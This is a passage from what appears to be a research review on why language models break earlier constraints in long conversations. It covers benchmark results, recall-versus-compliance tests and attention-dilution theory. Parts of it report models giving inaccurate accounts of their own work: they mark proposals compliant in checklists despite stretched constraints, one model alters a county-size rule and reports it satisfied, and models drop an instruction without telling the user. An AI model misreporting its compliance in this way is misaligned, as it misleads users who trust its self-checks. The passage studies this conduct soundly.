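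Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found no drop in performance on written puzzles either. In their LinearWorld task, three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model must say whether one is to the left or right of another. The models did no worse with five people than with three, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

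Rezaee and colleagues suggest that the larger group made some questions easier. With five people in the line, the swaps more often leave the order of the two people in the question unchanged, so a model can answer from the starting positions. The results partly support this. When Llama 3 70B answered without writing out its reasoning, it averaged about 71% overall with five people, but only 61% on questions where the order had changed. When it wrote out its reasoning, however, it improved with the larger group even on those harder questions, from about 87% to 91%.

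This result is limited evidence for other reasons too. Guessing is right half the time in this task, and three of the five models were already close to that after two swaps among three people, so they had little room to get worse. GPT-4o was nearly perfect with both group sizes, so it had little room to show a difference. The number of swaps also stayed the same as the group grew, so each person moved less often. Ten swaps move each person about seven times in a group of three and four times in a group of five.

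Some models did become less accurate with more people in a variant of the task where people move a given number of steps instead of swapping places. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from about 75% with three people to 65% with five, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 69% to 60%. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o did not fall. Extra people may therefore make weaker models less accurate. However, all the models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions were about people's positions, not about rules that a reply had to follow.

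### The missing experiment

No study appears to vary the number of entities and the length of the dialogue independently while measuring whether replies keep to the constraints. LinearWorld varies the number of people and the number of updates separately, but has no constraints. Yang, Zhu and colleagues vary the number of users, but this also increases the amount of information the model has to handle. The padding experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* separates the number of entities from length, but measures how models look up details internally. Shih and colleagues kept their groups at four participants because they expected larger groups to introduce memory failures from the longer context.

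A suitable experiment would repeat the earlier fourth-guest test, with the same controls, for every combination of, say, two, four and eight guests and 10, 40 and 160 messages. Each conversation would end with a request for separate plates.

The main score would count only how often Ana's plate contains nuts, since a menu for eight gives a model more plates to get wrong than a menu for two. A second score would count how often the model needlessly left nuts off another guest's plate at a meal where nuts were the obvious choice. If extra guests increased errors more after 160 messages than after 10, group size and conversation length would be worsening each other's effects. Repeating the experiment with a rule for every guest would show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of rules.

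Producing the conversations should not be hard. *MultiTalk* (2026) describes a program that writes dialogues with 2 to 9 participants and 50 to 300 turns, and sets the two numbers separately. It is meant to make training data for speech models, so researchers would still have to add the constraints and a way to check them.

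## Is the constraint forgotten, or remembered and not applied?

Models can usually restate a rule that they have just broken. Two studies from 2026 conclude from this that forgetting explains few of the failures they observed. Their evidence that models can restate the rules is mostly good. But asking a model for a rule also helps it find the rule, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what happened while the model was writing its reply.

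### Two copies of one conversation

Both studies rely on the forked test described earlier, in which the assistant continues the task in one copy of a conversation and, in the other, is asked to list the rules in force. If the assistant serves Ana nuts in the first copy but lists her rule in the second, that conversation shows a recall-compliance gap.

Researchers have to compare the copies one conversation at a time. If a model lists the rule in 80% of conversations and obeys it in 80%, the averages don't show whether it failed at both in the same conversations. Zhu and Yuan therefore record two values for each conversation, r for recall and b for behaviour, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The gap is the share of conversations in which r = 1 and b = 0.

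### StateTrack-Bench

Each conversation in Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, contains one lasting rule, which may be a numerical limit, an output format, a persona, a remembered fact or a conditional policy. Later messages stay on the topic without repeating the rule's wording, and some invite a reply that would break it. For example, a user who has demanded exactly three bullet points later asks for the pros and cons of each approach. The test request comes at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12. Seven models wrote 125 replies each, 875 in total.

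A reply counted as a success only if it followed the rule and answered the request. DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded every time, five other models between 90.4% and 98.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.4% of the time. Models did best with remembered facts, at about 95%, and worst with conditional policies, at about 84%. Remembered facts are the category closest to Ana's nut restriction.

That left 79 failures. In 70 of them, or 88.6%, the model restated the rule correctly in the other copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, but the pattern holds without it. The other models restated the rule correctly in 27 of their 32 failures, or 84.4%. Failures where the model could restate the rule made up only 8.0% of all 875 replies, or 3.6% without Gemini.

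The 88.6% figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because a reply could fail without breaking the rule. Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately in a smaller check of 70 replies. Thirty replies failed the combined standard, but 17 of those followed the rule and failed only the request. Of the 13 that broke the rule, the model restated it in 3. The other ten came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never restated the rule in this check, even when they followed it. Claude's failures include the refusal mentioned earlier, so in some of these cases the model may have retained the rule without restating it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the main test, where Gemini restated the rule after 43 of its 47 failures.

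In a check with two rules per conversation, models kept both rules in 76.5% of 34 replies and restated both in 73.5%. Eight replies broke at least one rule, five of them from Gemini, and the models recalled both rules in only two of the eight. This sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't support it either.

Another problem is that GPT-5.4 judged every reply, including its own, although Zhu and Yuan write that the judge never evaluated itself. Bias towards its own replies would hardly change the headline figure, since GPT-5.4 accounts for only 7 of the 79 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 200 of the replies again, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% and 91.5% of them, respectively, and ranked the models in the same order. However, both were also among the models tested.

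The judge's strictness matters more. Human raters agreed with the judge on 93.3% of a sample of 120 replies, and the judge was stricter on the rest. If that held for all 875 replies, people would have passed more than half of the 79 that the judge failed. The paper's figures also conflict in places. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

The most convincing result comes from a follow-up in which programs, not a language model, checked whether replies followed the rule. It left out Gemini and extended the conversations to 50 turns. At turn 50, 7 of 72 replies broke the rule, and the models restated it correctly in all seven cases. But five of the seven involved counting something in the reply, so the models may have miscounted. Leaving nuts off a plate takes no counting, so those five cases are weak evidence about Ana's dinner.

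### Pressure to improve a proposal

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) studied rules that the user's later requests put under strain. The benchmark, DriftBench, contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief sets out an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. One brief, on whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks, excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and bans simulations of how the disease spreads.

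Seven models wrote proposals for these briefs, for a total of 2,116 runs. In one condition, they wrote a single proposal. In the neutral condition, they wrote a first proposal, the user replied "Continue." four times, and they then wrote a final version. In the pressure condition, the user asked for something more novel and publishable, then a clearer mechanism, then one more component, then a tighter causal story. A fourth condition added checkpoints. In all four conditions, the models had standing instructions to refuse any change that would violate a hard constraint and to end each answer with a checklist of the constraints.

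After each of the first five turns, Kruthof forked the conversation and asked the model to repeat the constraints and banned moves word for word. Models averaged 97.3% at the fifth turn. Nearly all the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that hit a length limit. With a higher limit, Gemini also reached 100%.

Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model restated at least 80% of the items after turn 5 and the judge found that its final proposal did not fully respect every hard constraint. Two judges scored the same proposals:

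| Model | Rate, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Average share of constraints not fully met (Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

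The judges differ so much because the cutoff falls between 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the proposal fully and explicitly respects every constraint, and a 3 means that it stretches one or handles it ambiguously. Most scores were 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge gives many proposals a 3 instead of a 4. The judges agreed closely on how far pressure lowered each model's average score, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any of the rates in the table.

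The rates also don't show how much harm the conversation did. About 33% of proposals written in a single answer already fell short when GPT-5.4 scored Claude Sonnet's proposals and Opus scored the rest. The share was 31% in the neutral condition and 53% under pressure, so the additional turns made little difference unless the user asked for improvements.

The judges rated most of the breaches as mild. With Opus as judge, 91.1% of the "knows but violates" runs stretched a constraint without clearly violating one. With GPT-5.4, about two thirds did. But when Kruthof gave the judge a more sceptical prompt in a test covering five models, it found a clear violation in 87.0% of such runs.

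Human raters were also harsher than the main judge. Four people, including Kruthof, rated about 110 proposals, with three ratings for each constraint. Of the constraints they considered unmet, they marked 59 as violated and 47 as stretched. At least one clear violation appeared in 2 of 26 single-answer proposals and 15 of 41 written under pressure. On 486 constraints that both the raters and an automated judge assessed individually, the raters found 27 violations and the judge found none. Part of the difference may be that the judge, unlike the raters, saw the closing checklists in which models routinely declared their own proposals compliant. The raters also disagreed among themselves. For the same 55 proposals, one flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86.

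### What a correct answer proves

One of Kruthof's runs shows that a single correct answer may be weak evidence that a model has remembered a constraint. In its first proposal for the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the minimum county size from 10,000 residents to 1,000. It repeated the wrong number in every later checklist and marked the constraint as satisfied. When asked to reproduce the original brief, it gave 1,000 after turns 2 and 4, but the correct figure of 10,000 after turn 5.

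By then, the conversation contained two versions of the rule, the user's and the model's. Unlike the request for a final proposal, the test question pointed to the user's version by asking for the exact text of the original brief. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model knew the rule and chose to ignore it.

The same problem affects every forked test, because a question about rules can draw the model's attention to the sentence that states them when a request for a menu may not. Kruthof acknowledges that the test measures whether the constraints are available on request, not how much they influence the model as it writes.

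*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a direct question helps a model use an earlier fact. In one scenario, a user mentions in passing that there is a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and much later says "I've arrived." A helpful assistant would then mention the cello. When asked directly about such facts, such as where the cello was, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. Without the question, it brought up the relevant fact more than 90% of the time in the shortest conversations but less than 40% in the longest.

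These results suggest that models retrieve an earlier rule poorly when nothing in the latest message serves as a cue for it. In one group of tasks, the final message shared words with the rule, and performance stayed near 90% at 100,000 tokens. In most of the others, they shared no content words, and performance fell sharply. A request for an almond tart would provide a cue for Ana's restriction that a request for dessert would not.

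However, silence about the cello may not be a memory failure, since nobody asked for a reminder. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which the user had asked in general terms for a warning, which is closer to stating a constraint. In the cello type of task, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 57.4% to 100%. With 40,000 tokens of context it scored 80.6%, so even an explicit request became less effective. Newer models do better. Without any such request, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the warning in 98.2% of the ordinary conversations and 92.6% of those with 40,000 tokens. But it was also prone to false alarms, staying silent in only 44% of the ordinary-length cases where the danger had already passed.

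*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) reports a similar difference for personal preferences, including food allergies. In its opening example, an assistant has stored a user's peanut allergy and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The study tested 1,000 preferences, asking about each preference and making the practical request in separate sessions. When users had stated a preference outright, GPT-4o reported it 99.0% of the time but acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it reported. Gemini 3.1 Flash reported 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. Models were especially poor at using preferences related to health.

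*We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of long dialogues with fictional characters, found that the needed memory was in the model's input in 64 of 100 cases where the model failed to use it. Missing text therefore did not cause those 64 failures, but the result doesn't show whether the model retrieved the memory when it wrote its reply.

Some models can't even restate the rules. Varshney and Yadav had Llama 3.1 8B write out the current constraints before each answer, and its lists were right 0.3% of the time. The mistaken lists made its answers worse, lowering persistence by 0.21. A small model given several changing rules may therefore simply forget the constraint.

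### Looking at the reply while the model writes it

To show that a model had a rule active but didn't apply it, researchers need evidence from the reply itself. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer provides a little of that evidence. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines three conversations whose final answer depends on an earlier fact. All 24 attempts failed, although the model mentioned such a fact in its reasoning in 18 of them.

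In one of these conversations, a user who has high blood pressure and wants to lose weight later asks for a training plan to follow with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. In every attempt, the plan accounted for the partner's asthma and muscle goal but not the user's weight loss goal. In four attempts, the model's reasoning never referred back to the user's first message, and those plans also left out the blood pressure. The same kind of failure can therefore have two causes, even in one model on one request. Three conversations are too few to say how common each cause is.

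Hidden states provide another kind of evidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models lines such as "KEY1 = apple", followed by filler text and a second pair, and then asked for the first value. The models often gave the wrong value, in many cases the more recent one. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states. When Qwen2.5-3B answered incorrectly, the probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. In those cases, the correct value had reached the point where the model produced its answer, but the model gave a different one.

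This is closer to a rule that the model retrieves but fails to apply, though the task was artificial and also ended with a direct question. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) adds that reading information from a hidden state doesn't test what the model does with it. Even if a probe recovers more information than the model's output scores contain, that doesn't show that losing this information caused the mistake. Dokme and Heck's sorting of omitted constraints by hidden state has the same limitation.

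### Giving way to a later request

A model may also retrieve a rule but not apply it because the user's latest message pushes it toward a different goal. Kruthof's results fit this explanation better than weak retrieval. The checklists repeated the constraints at the end of nearly every answer, so the text was never far away, and the longest conversation took up only 6.3% of the model's context window. Failures also rose sharply after the user's first request for something more novel. In a separate set of scores for each turn, 42.1% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals fell short at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2, immediately after that request, and 86.8% by turn 5. There was no such jump when the user only said "Continue."

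TriggerBench shows this effect under more controlled conditions. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated request to the message that should prompt a warning, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 62.9% to 22.3%. The added request didn't conflict with any other instruction, but the model seems to have handled it and overlooked the need for a warning. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a related pattern for formatting rules, with the largest drops for rules that apply at the end of a reply.

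When instructions contradict each other, models don't always follow the latest one. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalizing field names. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order and placement. When the instructions came in separate messages, the later one won in 16 of 26 setups. A model that could run both with and without step-by-step reasoning counted as two setups. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, and the two gpt-oss models were almost evenly split.

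When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports the opposite for conflicts within one instruction, so the result may depend on the models or the kind of rule. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, the models mentioned the conflict in fewer than 3% of their replies to such pairs, so a user would rarely learn that the assistant had dropped a rule in favour of a newer request.

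Kruthof argues that deference to the latest message can't fully explain the results because seven models reacted very differently to identical prompts. This argument is weak, since models may differ in how readily they defer. A stronger objection is that the models might be balancing two goals, a better proposal and a compliant one, regardless of which came last. For example, adding a component to improve a proposal costs money, and under pressure models failed to meet resource limits in 25.7% of checks, more often than any other kind of constraint. But resource limits were also the hardest to meet across all conditions combined, and Kruthof found no clear sign that pressure affected some kinds of constraint more than others.

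DriftBench can't separate the two explanations, because the brief always comes first and the demands for improvement always come later. If models still broke as many constraints when the user asked for novelty first and gave the constraints last, recency could not be the cause.

The wording of the last message matters in the same way for Ana's dinner. If the user asks only for "the menu", nothing competes with the nut rule, so weak retrieval is the more likely reason for an almond tart. If the user asks for the richest dessert the assistant can think of, a conflict between goals is also plausible. The balance between these two causes may also vary between models. Kruthof's checkpoints, which made models go back over the brief, reduced the "knows but violates" rate for some models and left it almost unchanged for others.

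## Does an early constraint lose influence as the conversation grows?

An early constraint loses influence as text accumulates, at least in the small models where a researcher has measured this directly. One reason may be that the attention formula divides a fixed total of attention among all messages, so new messages can reduce the share left for older ones. Training can counteract much of this, and recent models often find a single fact in a very long text when a user asks for it. Researchers know much less about how well models keep following a rule that nobody mentions again.

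### Dividing a fixed total

An attention head begins by giving a score to each token it can read. It turns the current token's vector into a list of numbers called a query, and the vector of each readable token into a list of the same length called a key. To score token j, the head multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the lists' length, d:

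zⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

weight of token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

The softmax that sets an attention head's weights divides by a sum over every token the head can attend to. Each token added to the context adds a term to that sum, which slightly reduces the weight on the other tokens.

Suppose the sentence about Ana and nuts is 20 tokens long and an attention head gives every token the same score. The sentence then receives 20/n of the head's attention, where n is the number of tokens in the context. This share shrinks as the conversation grows, an effect called attention dilution. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of controlled text generation, proves that a fixed opening passage's share falls in proportion to 1/n whenever all tokens have the same expected score.

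The head can make up for the loss by scoring the sentence's tokens higher than the others. If each of the 20 tokens has an advantage of a over every other token, the sentence's share is:

20 exp(a) / (20 exp(a) + n − 20)

Setting this to 10% and solving for a gives a = ln((n − 20) / 180). The table shows the results for three lengths, along with the share the sentence would get if its advantage stayed at 2.4:

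| Tokens in the context | Share with equal scores | Advantage needed for a 10% share | Share with a fixed advantage of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 2.4 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 4.7 | 1.1% |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves in general form that added text eventually overwhelms any fixed advantage in a token's attention score, and that the advantage needed to keep the token's share of attention steady grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For heads whose scores depend only on distance, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives the exact weight on the target token as 1 / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of tokens and r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's.

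The required advantage grows slowly, however, because it rises with the logarithm of the conversation's length. The dinner conversation, at 10,000 tokens, needs an advantage of about 4.0, and a full window of a million tokens would need 8.6. Scores come from learned queries and keys, so training can produce gaps of this size. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token gives to the text before it. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the first three layers afterwards. Those trained gaps are well above 8.6, but they don't show that the model uses them to favor constraints.

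Dilution can therefore make a model lose track of earlier text, but it does not always do so. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact appeared in the input, even when the input nearly filled its context window. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports failures on the harder task of finding relevant documents in a collection of around a million tokens, and attributes them to attention spreading over more and more text.

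A direct question makes a high attention score more likely. The query for "What can't Ana eat?" can closely match the keys of the sentence about nuts, while the query for "Now give me the menu" may match them less well. This could explain why models in TriggerBench did so much better when the last message shared words with the earlier fact, but nobody has measured the attention scores in those conversations.

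### Drift within eight rounds

The idea that chatbots drift from their instructions because attention to those instructions decays comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message. One might be told to reply in French, for example, and the other to always be joyful. To test a round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with a fixed question, such as what the chatbot would do as a tourist in London. A program then scored the answer, in the French example for how likely it was to be in French.

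The system messages came from a set of 100, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to memorise. In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. LLaMA2-chat-70B also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which could only have come from that chatbot's messages.

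To look for a cause, Li, Liu and colleagues followed one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the 11th in the 24th layer, through 12 conversations and measured the share of its attention that went to the system message. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If the head had scored all tokens equally, the share would have fallen smoothly with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

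Simple dilution can't explain these steps. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's own words resemble what is already in the context, whereas the other speaker's words add something new. In a simplified transformer, they prove that the vectors of text the chatbot writes stay close to the range of directions the system message already covers. Random user text soon extends that range in every direction.

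The evidence that attention decay causes drift is only suggestive. The researchers tracked a single attention head out of about a thousand, and in a different model from the one whose drift they measured. They acknowledge observing only that the decay and the drift occurred together. Somewhat better evidence comes from split-softmax, their method for giving the system message a larger share of attention, which reduced the drift. Training from human feedback also raised that share in LLaMA2-7B, but it didn't stop the decline.

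### The same text after two different prompts

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not how much the information from those tokens changes the hidden states at later ones. Xiang measured that change using pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt mentions rain in Paris and the other mentions snow. Xiang followed both with the same Wikipedia passage and compared the hidden states at matching points in the passage. Since the passage is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

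The difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens. If every token received equal attention and the prompt acted only directly, α would be about 1. In the deeper layers of trained models, it was about 0.55 to 0.7. When α is 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of the difference after 100.

The effects of the largest and smallest prompt changes faded at nearly the same rate, although the largest change had a bigger effect at first. In the last layer that Xiang measured in trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change.

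Training made the fading faster. In untrained networks of the same design, the exponents in the deeper layers were only about 0.2 to 0.5. To explain this, Xiang distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect a later token. An attention head can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to an intermediate token whose hidden state already contains information from the prompt, which is the relayed route. In the dinner conversation, even the hidden states of the messages about trains may contain some information about the nut rule, although the messages don't mention it.

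The first layer has no relay because its input vectors for the shared passage are identical in both runs. In the later layers of untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference that remained at the end of the passage, and the relayed part faded slowly or hardly at all. Early in training, both the relayed part and the total difference began to fade faster. In the finished model, the relayed and non-relayed contributions partly cancel, so Xiang considers only their sum reliable.

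Xiang then tested whether dilution causes the fading by cancelling it. The test added an amount to the score of the prompt's tokens that grew with the logarithm of the context length, enough to offset dilution if the original scores were equal. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared passage. These are the exponents for trained Pythia-160m:

| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Increase in perplexity |
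|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Boost on the prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Boost on the text after it | 0.34 | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Both boosts raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so both did some damage. The placebo also slowed the fading, probably because the boosted tokens already carried traces of the prompt, but the real boost slowed it much more. When Xiang adjusted the boost separately for each head, the fading stopped or reversed, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, so the model was no longer working normally. The experiment is good evidence that fading in these networks depends on dilution, although the strongest result comes from that badly disrupted model.

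### How far these measurements reach

The trained models in Xiang's experiments had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the ones used for the hidden-state measurements had not been trained for dialogue. The longest passages were about 2,000 tokens. In the trained Qwen models, fading slowed in most layers toward the end of that range. In the first layer of the smaller Qwen model, attention to the prompt also swung about 30% above and below the expected curve. Extending the curve to a 10,000-token conversation, let alone to a large chatbot, would be a guess.

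The theorem in Xiang's title shows that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two runs must eventually vanish at a rate close to 1/t. It doesn't fill this gap, because the bound becomes informative only when the distance far exceeds the prompt's length multiplied by exp(Δ), where Δ is the highest score minus the lowest. If Δ is 17 and the rule is 20 tokens long, that product is about 480 million tokens. A large Δ could help a model resist dilution, but it also makes the bound uninformative at the lengths of real conversations.

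Xiang's results also cast doubt on attention weights as a measure of influence. In untrained networks, the weights on the prompt omit any influence relayed through intermediate tokens, and in trained networks they are distorted by attention sinks. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models learn to put it on the first few tokens, the only ones that every later token can read. Those tokens can receive a lot of attention without contributing any prompt-specific information. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the system message was at the start of the context, so part of the attention share they tracked may have gone to a sink.

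Sinks also leave less attention for everything else. If a sink always takes half, the 20-token rule gets 0.05% of the attention instead of 0.1% in a 20,000-token context where all other tokens score equally. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that this fixed loss hurts more in longer contexts, because the remaining half has to cover more text. By the formula above, though, the rule would need an extra score advantage of about 0.8 to keep 10% of the attention, whatever the context length. A head that can already produce large score gaps could probably add that much.

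The two studies suggest different answers to whether a model's own text weakens the influence of its instructions. The attention head that Li, Liu and colleagues tracked kept a steady share of its attention on the system message while the chatbot was writing. In a preliminary test, Xiang found that the prompt's trace in the hidden states faded about as fast whether the model or a person had written the later text. Both results could be right, since attention and hidden states are different measures. But Xiang's result means that an instruction may lose influence even if its share of attention stays level.

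The content of the later text seems to matter. When Xiang replaced the Wikipedia passage with Wikipedia sentences in random order, the prompt faded more slowly in the deeper layers of Pythia. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives a model more relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt, but hasn't tested this. If Xiang is right, thirty sensible messages about train times could weaken Ana's rule more than the same amount of incoherent text.

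### What the replies carry forward

A rule can outlast its trace in the hidden states if the model's own text keeps repeating it. Xiang tested this by letting two small models continue each prompt freely, 32 times per prompt. A simple classifier was then used to identify which of two prompts a continuation came from, based only on the words in a short stretch of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. When the prompts differed in language, its accuracy was 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance was 50%.

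The prompt's language persisted because the first words of the output were in that language, and every later word followed text already written in it. When the same passage followed each prompt, the trace of the prompt's language in the hidden states faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word, so better preservation in the hidden states doesn't explain the result. The test covered only three scenes, so the percentages are rough, but the explanation is convincing.

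Some rules should therefore keep their influence longer than others. If the user has asked for French, each reply in French gives the model another example to follow. The rule that Ana can't eat nuts gets no such support from replies about a leaking tap, which would be the same without it. When the user asks for the menu, the rule appears only in the original message and in any reply that acknowledged it.

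The same process can work against a rule once a reply has broken it. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts switched to another language, after which the newest text in the context no longer matched the prompt. In the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept repeating the wrong county size after writing it once. Likewise, if the user overlooked an almond tart, it would stay in the conversation as part of an apparently acceptable menu, closer to the next request than the rule it breaks.

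However, breaking a rule once doesn't make the next violation certain. McMillan's coding agent often resumed writing the required comment after first leaving it out. Even if it complied less often after the first omission, the omission may not be the cause. Sessions with an early omission may have involved code in which the agent was more likely to skip the comment.

### Why the middle is often weak

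Dilution affects all old text equally, but a model may also use a passage better or worse depending on its position. This position bias became widely known through *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. Models did best when the document came first or last, and GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when it was in the middle.

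Part of this pattern comes from the transformer's design. If a context has three tokens and a model's heads attend equally to every token they can read, the first token can read only itself, the second can read the first two, and the third can read all three. After one layer of attention, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of the three tokens. The next layer averages the three new vectors, all of which contain the first token. The first token then accounts for 61% of the third token's vector, the second for 28% and the third for 11%.

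A real transformer layer adds this mixture to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector with it. This is called a residual connection, and it helps the latest token keep its own information. Suppose each layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the three tokens account for 32%, 24% and 44% of the last token's vector, which is already a shallow U.

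Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, does this kind of calculation for long texts and many layers. The U-shaped pattern exists before training, even without position encoding, and the influence of the middle becomes extremely small as layers are added. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome this starting point. According to an MIT News report on related work, additional layers amplify the preference for early text, and training data can also add bias.

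Position encoding also affects the balance between early and recent text. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. This makes the effect of position on an attention score depend only on the distance between the two tokens. Scores tend to fall as that distance grows, which favours recent text. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), this effect competes with the growing influence of early tokens across layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add residual connections to the analysis and find that the combination often produces a U-shaped pattern, with more influence from the beginning and end of the text than from the middle.

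Distance alone doesn't explain why models make less use of information in the middle of the context. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) tested this by shrinking the rotary distances within a block of documents. In the unmodified model, this deepened the U-shaped performance curve, which should have become flatter if long distances were the only problem.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, conclude that the U-shaped curve is partly an adaptation to what training demands. They trained small models from scratch on simple memory tasks. The models became better at the end of the list when tasks required recent items, and better at the beginning when tasks required all items equally. Attention sinks contributed to the advantage at the beginning.

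Experiments that directly change attention link these theories to accuracy. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) strengthened the attention of Qwen3 models to the middle passages of a long input, and the dip in accuracy disappeared. Strengthening attention to all passages could make the dip slightly worse. This fits the softmax formula, in which raising every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged.

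### How strong the effect is now

The best models now show little position bias when finding an answer in a set of documents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents with the answer in one of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions per language, chance may explain some of a two-point gap, particularly because the measure always compares the highest and lowest scores. Most models still scored slightly higher when the answer was near the start or end, and this difference was smaller when DeepSeek models reasoned before answering. Gaps were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

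Models can still do much worse on a passage in the middle of a long context when the surrounding text resembles it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. With news and encyclopedia text as filler, three of the five older models lost at most 4 points when the problem was in the middle, though the small Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 in the longest contexts. When the filler was other maths problems without answers, four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, lost between 16 and 56 points.

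When the target problem was in the middle of the context, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models often seem to have answered the wrong question. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end restored their accuracy in contexts of 8,000 tokens, so they were able to solve it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be interference from similar questions rather than position alone.

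If constraints behave in the same way, seven other guests' diets could make a model more likely to lose track of Ana's rule than thirty messages about trains would. The risk might be greatest for a guest introduced halfway through, since models are also less reliable about entities in the middle of a list. This remains a guess, because the maths experiment did not test people or lasting rules.

### When an early message is in the middle

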